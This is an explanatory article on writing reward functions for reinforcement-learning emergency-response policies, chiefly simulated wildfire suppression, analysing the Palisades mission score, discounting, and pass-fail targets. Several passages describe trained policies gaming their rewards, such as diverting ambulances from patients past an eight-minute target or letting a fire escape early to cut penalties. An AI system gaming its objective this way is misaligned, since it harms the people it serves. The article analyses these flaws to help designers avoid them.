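# Designing reward functions for emergency-response policies with conflicting goals

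## What it means to train a policy for an emergency

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. A designer sets up a task, usually in simulation, and writes a reward function, a formula that gives each step of every attempt a numerical score. The program starts by choosing more or less at random and, over thousands or millions of attempts, shifts toward choices that earn a higher total score. The result is a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action. Researchers have trained such policies to direct simulated firefighting crews and aircraft, and the approach could in principle also apply to flood control or epidemic response.

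An emergency service usually has more than one goal. Tapley, Dotter and colleagues (2023) note in *Reinforcement Learning for Wildfire Mitigation in Simulated Disaster Environments* that some users may want to end a fire as quickly as possible, while others care more about keeping it out of specific areas. A trained policy pursues whatever mix of these goals its reward function rewards, so whoever writes that function also sets the priorities, even if they don't realize it.

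### One fire, step by step

*Brittle by Design?* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, 2026), for example, uses a simulator from the German Aerospace Center. One of its scenarios covers 10 by 10 km of coastal California and imitates the Palisades fire of January 2025. A fire starts at a random point and burns for an hour before anyone detects it. Ten aircraft then take off, and the policy gives each aircraft an order every ten simulated minutes. The episode (one complete simulated fire) ends when the fire is contained, when it crosses the edge of the region, or after 24 hours.

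The *state* is the description of the situation given to the policy at each step. Here it consists of 69 numbers. Most describe the weather, the time left until sunset, the fire's shape and position, and its distance from houses, water and flammable vegetation. The rest give each aircraft's position. A policy can respond only to what the state contains. The earlier *Leveraging High-Fidelity Digital Models and Reinforcement Learning for Mission Engineering* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, 2025) also included how much fuel each aircraft had left and whether it carried water, but the later version omits both. Both versions assume perfect, real-time information, which no incident commander has.

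The *action* assigns a tactic to each aircraft. A tactic either specifies what to protect (houses, water sources, highly flammable vegetation, or slopes where fire would run uphill) or sends the aircraft to help build a line around the fire. It also sets how the aircraft tracks its target and releases water. With 17 valid tactics and ten aircraft, there are about two trillion possible combinations at every step, far too many to try one by one.

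What happens after an order depends partly on chance. In the Palisades scenario, the wind direction varies randomly by up to 45 degrees to either side of the prevailing wind, so the same order in the same situation can save a street in one run and lose it in another. One good outcome is therefore weak evidence that an order was right, so training has to average over many fires.

The *reward* is the number that scores a step. Çetinkaya and colleagues first define a running score for the whole mission:

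$$M_t = 1 - 0.25\left(\frac{\text{area}_t}{\text{max area}} + \frac{\text{cost}_t}{\text{max cost}} + \frac{\text{emissions}_t}{\text{max emissions}} + \frac{\text{deaths}_t}{\text{max deaths}}\right) - \text{escape}_t$$

Each of the four fractions is the damage so far divided by the most the region could suffer, and the last term changes from 0 to 1 if the fire crosses the region's edge. The reward at each step is the change in this score, $r_t = M_t - M_{t-1}$. Since damage only accumulates, the reward is never positive, and a policy can do no better than keep the losses small.

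Training aims at the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Çetinkaya and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99. At ten minutes a step, a loss six hours ahead counts at about 70% of its size, and a loss 24 hours ahead at about 24%. Without discounting, the return would equal the final score minus the starting score. With discounting, the same damage counts less if it comes later, so the objective already includes a small preference for later damage over earlier damage.

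The policy is a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers, that turns the state into a probability for each tactic. Training adjusts those numbers by trial and error. The researchers ran 128 copies of the simulator side by side and let the network choose tactics, almost at random at first. A second network learned to predict the return from each state. When a tactic led to a better return than predicted, the training algorithm, the widely used proximal policy optimization, adjusted the first network to make that tactic more likely in similar states. After a worse return, it made the tactic less likely. The algorithm capped each adjustment so that one lucky batch of fires couldn't undo earlier learning. The simulators then ran again with the updated policy, for 150,000 fires in all. No fire chief takes part in this process, so apart from the menu of tactics, the reward is the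 only way anyone's preferences reach the policy.

The trained policy kept 98.1% of 1,000 new simulated Palisades fires inside the region, compared with 87.9% for randomly chosen tactics and 87.4% for a fixed rule that sent one type of aircraft to protect houses and the other to protect water sources.

### Whose goals the reward contains

The researchers call their mission score notional, and it serves their purpose, but it contains judgements that a fire service might dispute. They set maximum deaths equal to the region's population, so the death of 1% of the residents lowers the score by 0.0025, the same as burning 1% of the maximum area. A fire that crosses the edge of the map lowers the score by a full point, as much as total destruction on all four measures combined.

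It helps to distinguish three parties. The *user* is the person or body whose goals the policy is meant to serve, such as a fire service or a county government. The *designer* writes the reward function. The people affected live with the results, but may have had no say in the goals or the reward function.

Designers also usually work by trial and error, attaching numbers to events, training a policy and changing the numbers until its behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object that engineers must then guess both what the decision maker wants and how changing the numbers will change the behaviour. They add that the method searches only a few of the possible formulas, so an acceptable policy may be far from the best one available. In their reservoir example, they think a government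 should make the trade-offs, not engineers. They argue from how the method works rather than from experiments, though the equal weights in the Palisades score are a fair illustration of their point. Somebody has to write a formula in any case, so the practical issue is whether the user sees the trade-offs before the designer fixes them.

The people affected often disagree among themselves. Farmers downstream of the reservoir want water stored for the summer, while residents on the shore want the lake kept low enough not to flood them. In a wildfire, the people affected include the responders. In NEPM's *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones* (2026), Joe Stutler, a firefighter with nearly 60 years' experience, observes that requesting a water drop transfers risk to the aircrew. The Palisades score has no separate term for that risk.

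### Two plans and no winner

The following example and its numbers are invented. A fire is burning near a protected zone, an area such as a town or reservoir that the user considers worse to lose than an area of the same size elsewhere. Two plans are available.

| | Hours to containment | Protected zone lost |
|---|---|---|
| Plan F (fast) | 6 | 3 square km |
| Plan P (protective) | 10 | 0.5 square km |

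Plan F is better on time and plan P is better on land. Time and land are each an *objective*, a quantity the user wants high or low. A designer can keep the objectives separate by giving the policy a *reward vector* at each step, with one number per objective, instead of a single sum. Adding up each number over the episode gives a vector of returns. With time first, land second, and signs chosen so that higher is better, the return vector is (−6, −3) for F and (−10, −0.5) for P.

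Vectors can't always be ranked the way single numbers can. Hayes and colleagues use the standard test, under which one policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A plan that took 11 hours and lost 3 square km could be discarded, because P is better on both objectives. Neither F nor P dominates the other. The policies that no other policy dominates form the *Pareto front*, and if F and P are the only serious candidates, both lie on it.

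Choosing between plans P and F requires a *utility function*, a rule that turns the outcomes on several objectives into one measure of worth to the user. The simplest kind is a *weighted sum*, which multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results. Plan P takes four hours longer than F and saves 2.5 square kilometres, so a weighted sum ranks P higher if the user would accept more than 1.6 hours of delay to save one square kilometre, and ranks F higher if the user would accept less. A town with a hospital at its edge might instead reject any plan that loses more than one square kilometre, however fast it is. That rule is also a utility function, though not a weighted sum.

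More simulated fires would make the four figures in the table more precise, and might even reveal a third plan that beats both, but they would not supply the 1.6. Flying hours have a price and houses have an insured value, which narrows the disagreement but does not settle it. Counting only what has a price, and treating a pound spent on aviation fuel the same as a pound of damage to somebody's home, is itself a choice of utility function, and that choice belongs to the user.

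### The simulators behind the research

These policies cannot be trained by trial and error on real fires, so nearly everything known about them comes from simulators, which differ a good deal in what they model.

Many studies use a grid fire, which researchers call a cellular automaton. The map is a grid of cells, each unburned, burning or burned, and simple local rules spread the fire. In the version by Çakır, Darvariu and colleagues (2025), in *JaxWildfire*, an unburned cell catches fire in a given step with probability

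$$p = 1 - e^{-s\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ adds up the influence of its burning neighbours, greater downwind and uphill, and $s$ is how readily the cell's own vegetation ignites. The attraction is speed. Çakır and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning needs millions of interactions, which makes detailed physics-based models such as FARSITE and ELMFIRE, both in operational use, too expensive for training. The price is realism. *Spatiotemporal Wildfire Prediction and Reinforcement Learning for Helitack Suppression* (2026), which trains a single simulated helicopter on a grid fire, omits solar radiation and long-term humidity.

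Simulating a fire on a grid can still allow for a fairly elaborate response. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) presents FLARE, a benchmark with four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft on a 64 by 64 grid. Their shared reward is the negative of the burning added at each step, and every cell counts the same regardless of location. Under that reward, the three square kilometres that plan F gives up would count the same as three square kilometres of empty scrub.

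Tapley and colleagues' simulator, SimFire, also runs on a grid, but it computes fire spread with the Rothermel equations, a 1972 model that fire managers still use. The model uses fuel, moisture, wind and slope to estimate how fast a surface fire advances. SimFire can also load the terrain and vegetation of a real place. For one experiment near Coalinga, California, they trained a single simulated firefighter across 14,000 fires and about 8.3 million time steps.

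Other environments resemble video games. *HIVEX* (2025) includes a three-dimensional island with a village, where three aeroplanes collect water and drop it on a fire. Each aeroplane receives eight numbers and a small camera image, and its policy can only steer and release water. *LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems* (2025) uses the same island to study how a language model can pass human instructions to the aeroplanes' policies. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) extends CREW-Wildfire, which has teams of firefighters, drones and helicopters, to 25 missions. Language models, rather than policies trained on a reward, control these teams. Such game-like environments are good for studying coordination but less reliable for estimating how many hectares a real fire would burn.

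A policy also depends on the fires it was trained on. Çetinkaya and colleagues used a second scenario, a hypothetical and much harder fire in the Pyrenees, with the same fleet and the same form of reward. The policy trained on Palisades kept only 6.2% of the Pyrenees fires inside the region, hardly better than the 5.5% for random tactics, while a policy trained on the Pyrenees scenario kept 15.5%.

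### Use in real incidents

A search of wildfire news from 2025 and 2026 found no case of a learned policy directing crews or aircraft at a real incident, though an unpublicised deployment is possible. The search did not cover ambulance dispatch, floods or epidemics.

Agencies do use automation for narrower jobs. According to Mother Jones' *The future of wildfire response* (2026), US federal agencies fly drones to map fires, find hotspots and light prescribed burns, and are testing drones that drop water and foam. The US Forest Service is also testing robotic ground vehicles, which are not ready for routine operations.

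The Californian company Seneca has gone further, with a squadron of five drones that fly to a fire and attack it with little human intervention. Firefighters still choose which fire to attack and mark areas for the drones to avoid, according to TechSpot's *Fire departments are testing autonomous drones that fight wildfires*. By November 2026 the drones had worked only on prescribed burns, with support from Seneca's staff. The fire department in Aspen, Colorado, hoped to start its own programme as early as 2027. Stutler told NEPM that he had yet to see any results.

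Competitions and trials support the same conclusion. XPRIZE (2026) ran an $11 million wildfire contest with a track for autonomous response, and its finalists faced test fires in Alaska. Anduril Industries took first place in that track, according to T&D World's *XPRIZE and PG&E Award $3.5 Million to Teams to Advance Wildfire Detection*. Yet its aircraft failed to detect either of its first two test fires, and nobody won the grand prize, as Mouallem recounts in *How to win an XPRIZE*. In a field trial near Nîmes, Airbus used AI to calculate flight paths and water-release points and sent them to a helicopter. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Airbus links aircraft, drones, and AI for networked wildfire response* (2026) does not indicate that reinforcement learning produced them. The British government has announced a Wildfires AI Unit to detect fires, track their spread and help coordinate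 the response, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Turns to AI Wildfire Detection*. The planned coordination work is the closest of these tasks to what the simulated policies do.

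## Turning responders' goals into quantities a simulator can measure

Emergency services already write down their goals, usually as a short ranked list. FEMA's *Overall Priorities*, part of the US disaster agency's training for incident commanders, ranks life safety first, stabilising the incident second and preserving property third. A related FEMA lesson, *NIMS Guiding Principles*, places the environment alongside property.

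A simulator cannot score a list like that. It can report which cells burned and when, so a designer has to attach a number to each priority and then decide how much of one is worth how much of another. The list gives little help with these tradeoffs. FEMA warns trainees that the order is not a sequence of steps, since crews often work on several priorities at once. The order also doesn't specify how much risk to a crew is acceptable to protect a reservoir.

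The US wildfire agencies accept some danger to people in order to protect land and property, but they don't publish how much danger they accept for how much protection. *Federal Wildland Fire Management Policy and Doctrine* (2023), part of the National Interagency Fire Center's (NIFC) operating standards, calls protecting human life "the single, overriding priority". Taken literally, that would stop crews from fighting any fire, because any fire can kill a firefighter. But NIFC also accepts that a hazard-free workplace is not achievable, and asks fire personnel to determine an acceptable level of risk.

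Human life comes first, but the other priorities have no fixed order. Managers set priorities among communities, infrastructure, other property, and natural and cultural resources according to their value, human health and safety, and the cost of protection. Once an agency commits people to a fire, those people become the highest value to protect, a rule that is easy to leave out of a simulation.

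### When burning is not a loss

Most of the simulators described so far treat every burnt cell as damage. Fire managers don't always. US incident reports have offered four strategies, which Pietruszka, Calkin and colleagues, in *A Call to Action*, set out as follows:

- *Full suppression* means completing a line around the fire and cooling the hot spots that threaten it.
- *Point or zone protection* defends particular assets without directly stopping the fire's spread.
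- *Confinement* restricts the fire to a defined area, mainly by means of natural barriers.
- *Monitoring* means collecting data on the fire and its effects.

A reward for rapid containment fits only the first of these. Under point protection, a fire can spread for days even when the strategy is working.

Franz (2023), in *Translating Flexibility into Feasibility*, interviewed 26 people with fire-management experience in the American Southwest about fires managed for objectives other than full suppression. Many forests there evolved with frequent, mild fire, and decades of suppression have left them dense and prone to severe fires. Some interviewees therefore judged a fire by whether it burned at low to medium severity and opened up overgrown stands. Others counted the buildings and habitats left unharmed. A few considered any fire on the landscape a success.

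The most common official measure, acres treated, caused problems. One manager wanted both 4,000-acre burns in the backcountry and 300 acres of careful work beside houses, but a plain total makes one such burn worth about 13 times as much as the work beside houses. An acre burnt by a lightning fire can be progress or damage, and it may not count towards the target at all unless the local land management plan already calls for fire there.

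Burnt area alone doesn't distinguish harmful fire from beneficial fire. A reward function could make that distinction if the simulator reported how severely each cell burned and the user supplied a map of where mild fire is welcome. The function would then count severe burning as a loss everywhere and mild burning as a gain inside the marked areas.

Whether to count all burnt area as a loss also depends on the year. Franz recounts a 1935 Forest Service policy that every fire be under control by 10 o'clock the next morning, and federal guidance from 2009 that let managers pursue several objectives on one fire. Current policy is closer to the 1935 one. The Forest Service's *Chief's 2026 Fire Letter of Intent* (2026) places every unplanned fire on national forest land under a full suppression strategy, with direct tactics when conditions allow and indirect tactics when necessary. A designer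 working for the Forest Service in 2026 would therefore have good reason to count all burnt area as a loss, though ten years earlier the designer would have needed to ask the agency first.

Strategy labels don't define the goals for a reward function either. In *Directive to Standardize Wildland Fire Terminology and Align Systems/Tools*, Christopher (2026), chair of the federal Fire Management Board, told the agencies to replace "full suppression" and "managed fire" with *direct extinguishment*, which means attacking the flame front, and *indirect confinement*, which means working away from it to steer or contain the fire. The new terms describe what crews do but don't specify what they are trying to save, which a reward function needs. Pietruszka and colleagues similarly complain that, under the old terms, two fires with the same nominal strategy could differ widely in tactics, resources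 and duration.

### What to count, and for how long

Once the user has settled on the goals, each goal needs a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it.

The mission score from Çetinkaya and colleagues measures life safety by "casualties", which they define as lives lost, so it leaves out injuries and smoke exposure. A simulator could instead count the residents of places the fire reaches. This avoids estimating how many of them would die, but the count relies on a map of where people live, which doesn't change when a town evacuates, so an empty town scores the same as a full one.

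A simulator could easily reward progress in stabilising the incident by counting metres of fireline built, but this measures effort. Pietruszka and colleagues cite research on large US fires in which only about a third of the constructed line ended up stopping the fire. Rewarding every metre equally would give a policy no incentive to build line where it is likely to stop the fire.

The unit also matters. Measuring property in euros can make one expensive house count for more than several cheap ones, while counting homes treats them all alike. There is no technically correct choice. A county worried about its tax base could reasonably prefer euros, while a charity that rehouses families could prefer to count homes.

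The simulated Palisades fires end after 24 hours at most, whereas the researchers say the real one lasted 31 days. Their containment figures are the share of fires that did not cross the edge of the map, so a fire still burning inside the map at hour 24 counts as contained.

Pietruszka and colleagues note that US agencies stop 98% of fires on the first attempt, and argue that this success has left the remaining 2% to burn through unbroken fuel, where fires spread faster and burn more severely. On their account, each fire stopped quickly adds a little to the damage from some later fire. A simulation of a single fire cannot penalize a policy for this long-term effect, even if the episode is extended by a week. A designer could add an estimate of future risk to the score at the end of each episode, but the estimate would have to come from a separate model of how forests regrow and reburn.

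### Exchange rates inside the Palisades score

Hectares, euros, tonnes and deaths have no common unit, so designers usually *normalise* them by dividing each quantity by a maximum, then add the fractions. The choice of maximum also determines how much each quantity counts.

The Palisades score, which Çetinkaya and colleagues call a measure of effectiveness, does this for burnt area, cost, emissions and deaths, and gives each fraction a weight of a quarter. Take a region of 100 square km with $N$ residents. Burning one square km lowers the score by $0.25 \times 1/100$, and $D$ deaths lower it by $0.25 \times D/N$. The two losses are equal when

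$$\frac{D}{N} = \frac{1}{100}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D = \frac{N}{100}.$$

In an invented region with 20,000 residents, one square km of burnt land therefore counts as much as 200 deaths.

The researchers' maxima allow the same calculation for their three regions: Palisades, the Pyrenees, and Salamis, an Aegean island used only for testing. The first four rows below are their figures, and the last three are calculated from them, taking each term of the score separately.

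| | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum burnt area (hectares) | 9,087 | 9,938 | 4,146 |
| Maximum cost (€ million) | 191,106 | 17,509 | 13,993 |
| Maximum emissions (tonnes of CO₂) | 131,224 | 2,364,064 | 714,009 |
| Maximum deaths | 300,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Deaths equivalent to 1 square km burnt | 3,301 | 101 | 145 |
| Property damage equivalent to one death | €0.64 million | €1.75 million | €2.33 million |
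| CO₂ equivalent to one death | 0.44 tonnes | 236 tonnes | 119 tonnes |

In Çetinkaya and colleagues' score for the Palisades scenario, one square km of burnt land counts for more than 3,300 deaths, and one tonne of carbon dioxide counts for more than two deaths. They put the real fire's death toll at 12. In the score, those 12 deaths count as much as 0.36 hectares of burnt land, or about half a football pitch.

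It would be unfair to read these rates as their view of what a life is worth, since their subject was coordinating aircraft. But no fire service would knowingly agree to the rates, and they are easy to miss in a formula with four equal weights.

Most of the distortion comes from the maximum for deaths, which is the region's entire population of 300,000. Fires sometimes burn a large part of a 10 by 10 km map, but they almost never kill everyone living there. Dividing deaths by a number they almost never approach makes the fraction tiny, so it has very little influence on the policy. If the designer replaced 300,000 with 100, one square km would count as much as 1.1 deaths. A fire killing more than 100 people could then push the score below its lower limit of −1, but that seems a minor drawback.

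Separate maxima for each region cause a further problem when one policy has to serve several regions. Çetinkaya and colleagues trained one of their policies on Palisades and the Pyrenees together. In that training, a death in the Pyrenees lowered the score 30 times as much as a death in Palisades. A tonne of carbon dioxide counted 18 times as much in Palisades as in the Pyrenees, although it has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. Scaling by region does stop the larger or richer region from dominating the training. A designer can keep that benefit by multiplying each region's total score by a single number, which leaves the relative weights of deaths, land and money the same everywhere.

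It is safer to choose the exchange rates first and derive the constants from them. A user might decide that one death is as bad as losing 40 square km of scrub. The designer can then pick any scale that suits the training algorithm, as long as it preserves that ratio.

### Counting the same land more than once

The four fractions also overlap. In both versions of the score, "cost" means the cost of the burnt area and "emissions" means the carbon dioxide released from it, so burnt area affects the score directly and again through each of these terms. If every square km had the same cost and emissions, burning one square km would lower the score by 0.0075 instead of 0.0025. That is as much as 600 deaths would lower it in the invented region of 20,000 people.

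Çetinkaya and colleagues explain that, in the simulator, burning urban areas account for most of the deaths and cost, while burning forest accounts for most of the emissions. As a simplified, invented example, suppose a region contains 20 square km of town and 80 square km of forest. The town accounts for all the deaths and cost, spread evenly across its area, and the forest accounts for all the emissions, also spread evenly.

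| Loss of score per square km burnt | Town | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Area term | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Cost term | 0.0125 | 0 |
| Emissions term | 0 | 0.0031 |
| Deaths term | 0.0125 | 0 |
| Total | 0.0275 | 0.0056 |

Together, the four terms reduce to a single weight for each type of land, with a square km of town counting as much as about five of forest. Without the burnt-area term, it would count as much as eight. A designer who adds burnt area as a sensible fourth goal therefore moves the policy towards treating all land alike, perhaps unintentionally.

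The relative values of town and forest also depend on how much of each the map contains. If the town covered 5 square km and the forest 95, the same arithmetic would make a square km of town worth about 20 of forest. This is because a quarter of the score would be divided among fewer houses, even though nobody's opinion of houses had changed.

Reward terms can reasonably overlap, because a user may care about lost habitat, lost money and carbon as three separate harms, and one burnt hectare can cause all three. But equal weights on overlapping terms don't give equal weight to separate goals. A designer can check the weights by picking a few typical patches of land, calculating the total loss from burning each one, as in the table, and asking the user whether the ratios look right.

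The Palisades score omits some costs that fire services care about, including the cost of flying. A C-130 air tanker can cost more than $6,000 an hour to operate, and a 5,000-gallon retardant drop another $15,000, according to Evans, Bagdatli and Mavris in *Applying Optimization Methods to Wildfire*. US federal policy is to suppress fires at minimum cost, after considering safety, benefits and the values to be protected. But a response policy trained on the Palisades score gets no reward for sending an aircraft back to base, even when its next drop would save almost nothing.

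### The edge of the map

All these rates matter less in practice than the penalty for escape. In the Palisades scenario, the one-point penalty for a fire crossing the edge equals the penalty for 1.2 million deaths, which is four times the region's population.

This one term dominates the published results. The policy trained on Palisades averaged 0.972 and random tactics averaged 0.860, a gap of 0.112. At one point per escape, the difference in escape rates accounts for 0.102 of that gap, or about 90%. Çetinkaya and colleagues similarly observe that simulated missions ended with scores either close to 1 or below zero, and that the share of contained fires accounted for most of the difference between policies.

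In FEMA's terms, this puts stabilising the incident ahead of life safety. One reasonable defence is that the simulation stops when the fire escapes, so the penalty has to represent all the harm the fire would go on to do outside the simulated area, including any deaths. But in that case the penalty should depend on what lies outside, and it is one point whether the fire is entering a suburb or empty scrub.

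### Four separate measures for one retardant drop

Evans and colleagues, at Georgia Tech, defined four *cost functions* (scores for which lower is better) and looked for the best action under each one separately, rather than adding several harms together. The action was a single drop of fire retardant on the edge of a simulated fire near Happy Camp, California, two days after ignition. They used a search method, not a trained policy, to look for the location with the lowest cost. For each candidate location, a fire-growth program called FlamMap recalculated when the fire would reach each of 741,600 cells.

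The first cost function is burnt area, the number of cells reached multiplied by the area of a cell. The second, which they call the fire score, also takes account of time:

$$s = \frac{\sum (m - c)}{m\,a}$$

Here $c$ is the minute at which fire reaches a cell, $m$ is the length of the simulation and $a$ is the area of a cell. The sum covers the cells that burn. Since $a$ is the same for every cell, each one effectively contributes $1 - c/m$, which is almost 1 if the cell burns at the start and almost 0 if it burns at the end. So delaying the fire improves the score even if the same land eventually burns. That suits a user who needs time to evacuate a valley or wait for rain.

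How much this measure rewards delaying the fire depends on the simulation length, $m$. In a four-day simulation, a cell that burns after one day contributes 0.75 and a cell that burns after three days contributes 0.25, a ratio of three to one. In an eight-day simulation, the same two cells contribute 0.875 and 0.625, a ratio of 1.4 to one. A longer simulation captures more of the fire but weakens the preference for early protection.

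The third cost function normalises each cell's fire arrival time and population density, multiplies them, and sums the products across all cells. If later arrival gave a higher normalised value, the sum would rise as people gained time to escape, and minimising it would bring the fire to them sooner. Evans and colleagues don't spell out the normalisation, but they presumably reversed the scale so that earlier arrival counts as worse. Testing any such formula on two fires whose ranking is obvious can catch this kind of error before the formula is used in an optimiser.

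The fourth is the total carbon dioxide emitted. It has no time component, and it depends on estimates of how completely each fuel burns.

Evans and colleagues conclude that, for these fires, the choice of measure affected the best drop less than the choice of search method did. The evidence for this is thin, because the three search methods often disagreed about the best location under the same measure, which makes any effect of the measure hard to isolate. The map also held only a little over 1,000 people, with no more than four in any cell. The researchers suggest that the population may have been too small or too evenly spread to shift the best drop towards it, and that noise may explain the agreement between measures. A fire beside a dense suburb would be a fairer test of whether the measure matters.

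In an eight-day fire with the wind blowing towards the north-west, the lowest burnt area and the lowest emissions that any search found came from a drop due north. Most people would expect the drop to be directly downwind, where eight of the 12 searches placed it.

The length of the simulation had a clearer effect. With four days of simulated fire, the recommended locations were scattered, and for one fire they lay on every side of it. With eight days, they mostly clustered in one or two places. The longer simulations took more than five times as long to run. That is tolerable when choosing one drop, but a serious drawback for reinforcement learning, which needs many thousands of simulated fires.

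### What a pass-or-fail target hides

The end of the simulation acts as a hidden deadline in a measure of burnt area. A cell counts in full if it burns one minute before the end, but not at all if it would burn one minute after. Ambulance response-time targets have the same kind of deadline, but it is easier to see.

In an invented example, the target is to reach urgent patients within 8 minutes. Dispatch plan A reaches 80 of 100 patients in 7.5 minutes and the other 20 in 30 minutes. Plan B reaches all 100 in 8.5 minutes. Plan A meets the target for 80% of patients and plan B for none, even though B's average response time is 8.5 minutes against 12 for A, and nobody under B waits 30 minutes.

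A policy trained to maximise the share of patients reached within eight minutes would learn to divert ambulances away from people who had already waited longer than that. After eight minutes, the reward for reaching a patient is zero, whether the ambulance arrives at minute nine or minute 60, while a new call nearby might still earn a point. A human dispatcher with the same target would probably refuse to divert the ambulance, but a trained policy has only the reward to guide it. The target also measures arrival rather than survival, so it gives a cardiac arrest and a broken hip the same value if both fall into the urgent category.

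Average response time avoids a sharp cutoff at eight minutes, but many short waits can obscure a few very long ones. Adding the time within which the service reaches 90% of patients reveals more of those long waits. If medical data allow, a designer can instead score each call by the patient's estimated chance of survival given the arrival time, using a separate survival curve for each condition. This score is closer to what the user wants, but it depends on how good the curves are.

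The 10 o'clock rule of 1935 was a target of this kind. Under the rule, crews got no credit for slowing a fire they could not control by the next morning. The escape penalty in the Palisades score works similarly, but the episode also ends when the fire crosses the edge of the map, so no further damage accumulates. If a fire is certain to escape, the final score is therefore better when it escapes early, before much of the map has burned. Discounting during training favors a later escape, but the final score used to compare policies is not discounted.

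## Writing speed and place into the reward

Suppose a user cares about the hours to containment and the area of protected zone lost. The designer still has to decide how large each penalty or bonus should be and when in the episode the policy receives it. Both decisions affect which plan scores best, and the timing is easy to overlook.

### The weight at which the best plan changes

The simplest reward for these goals charges 1 point for every hour the fire stays uncontained and $w$ points for every square km of protected zone that burns. For plans F (6 hours, 3 square km lost) and P (10 hours, 0.5 square km lost) from the first section, the returns without discounting are

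$$G_F = -(6 + 3w), \qquad G_P = -(10 + 0.5w).$$

Plan P has the higher return when $6 + 3w > 10 + 0.5w$, which simplifies to $w > 1.6$, the exchange rate from the first section.

The user supplies $w$, but the switching point of 1.6 comes from the simulated results of the two plans. If P saved only 1.5 square km in a more realistic simulator, the switching point would move to $4/1.5$, or about 2.7. A county that had chosen a weight of 2 would then get plan F instead of plan P, although its opinion of the zone had not changed.

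The exact weight hardly matters unless it is near the switch. With only these two plans available, weights of 2 and 20 lead to the same choice, while 1.5 and 1.7 lead to opposite ones. A designer who knows roughly where the switch lies can ask the user whether saving a square km is worth about an hour and a half of delay, which is easier to answer than what the exact weight should be.

Simulators count steps rather than hours, so changing the step length changes the hourly penalty unless the designer also adjusts the penalty per step. At ten minutes a step, a penalty of 1 point per step is 6 points per hour, and the preferred policy switches at a zone weight of 9.6 points per square km. If the designer later shortens the step to five minutes but keeps the same penalty per step, the hourly penalty rises to 12 points and the switch moves to 19.2. A zone weight of 12 would then favour F instead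 of P.

### Time costs and containment bonuses

A fixed penalty per step penalizes every hour equally. Containing the fire at hour 6 instead of hour 7 improves the total reward by as much as containing it at hour 19 instead of hour 20. The penalty also stops when the episode ends, so a policy can sometimes reduce its total penalty by letting the fire escape early. A later section covers this fault.

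The size of a time penalty matters as much as its presence. In the aerial firefighting task in *HIVEX*, a policy loses 1/3,000 of a point per step and an episode lasts at most 3,000 steps, so the total time penalty is at most 1 point. The penalty for letting the fire come within 150 units of the village centre is 50 points, so the time penalty is too small to outweigh protecting the village.

*HIVEX* gives a 10-point bonus when the fire on the island is out, whether or not the aeroplanes helped. Without discounting, the bonus is the same at step 100 as at step 2,900, so it rewards getting the fire out before the episode ends but gives no extra credit for doing so sooner. That would suit a user with a real deadline, such as a windstorm forecast for the evening, provided the designer stops offering the bonus when the storm is due.

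The next table compares plans F and P under several rewards, all without discounting. The last reward applies a single penalty when fire first enters the protected zone.

| Reward | Plan F | Plan P | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per hour | −6 | −10 | F |
| +10 at containment | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| −1 per hour, −1 per square km of zone | −9 | −10.5 | F |
| −1 per hour, −2 per square km of zone | −12 | −11 | P |
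| −1 per hour, −20 if fire enters the zone | −26 | −30 | F |

Discounting shrinks a late bonus more than an early one. With ten-minute steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 100 points is worth 70 points at hour 6, 55 at hour 10, 30 at hour 20 and 24 at hour 24. Earning the bonus four hours sooner therefore adds 15 points early in the fire but only about 6 near the end.

For fires that the policy does contain, a discounted bonus and a discounted time cost are actually the same incentive. A cost of $c$ per step over $n$ steps adds up to

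$$-c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} = \frac{c\,\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} - \frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

At a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 1 point per step until containment ranks contained fires exactly as a 99-point bonus at containment would, because the two discounted totals differ by the same amount for every plan that contains the fire. The two rewards treat fires still burning at the time limit differently. With a 24-hour limit, the bonus scores such a fire about 24 points below one contained at the last step, while the time cost scores both the same.

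### Discounting as a priority

The discount factor determines how much later damage counts, though researchers often treat it as a technical setting. Çetinkaya and colleagues list theirs, 0.99, among the training parameters, next to the learning rate. As the first section noted, it shrinks damage at hour 24 to about 0.24 of its size. If a score counted houses, a policy trained this way would earn more for saving one house in the first ten minutes than for saving two at hour 12. A user who minds the loss of a house equally at any hour would disagree with that ranking.

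The effect of the discount factor also depends on the length of a step. If the designer shortened the steps from ten minutes to one and kept the factor at 0.99, damage at hour 24 would count for less than a millionth as much as the same damage at the start. To keep the original weighting, the designer would need a factor of about 0.999.

Discounting also lowers the weight at which the preferred plan changes from F to P. Suppose the fire reaches the zone at hour 5 under both plans. The extra delay under plan P falls between hours 6 and 10, after the land is lost, so discounting reduces the penalty for delay more than the penalty for lost land. With a discount factor of 0.99 per ten-minute step, the weight at which the plans switch drops from 1.6 to about 1.33. A user with a weight of 1.5 would prefer plan F, but training would favour plan P.

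The effect is largest for the one-point escape penalty in the Palisades scenario. The policy avoids the penalty if the fire is still inside the map when the episode ends, so it scores better by delaying an escape, even when the escape is certain.

Each extra hour of delay shrinks the penalty by about 6%, a surprisingly large effect. This is equivalent to saving 21 of the 91 square km that could burn in the region, if we count only the score's term for burnt area.

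Training can therefore favour a policy that the published score ranks lower. In an invented example, one policy lets a fire escape at hour 6, after damage worth 0.02 points, and another holds it until hour 18, after damage worth 0.10. The first policy has the better final score, −0.02 against −0.10, but its training return is about −0.72, while the second policy's is no worse than −0.44. A fire service might also prefer the second policy, because the extra 12 hours would give people more time to evacuate, but nobody chose how much those hours should be worth in the reward.

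A little algebra shows what the discounted return measures. Since each reward is the change in the mission score $M_t$, the return over an episode of $T$ steps is

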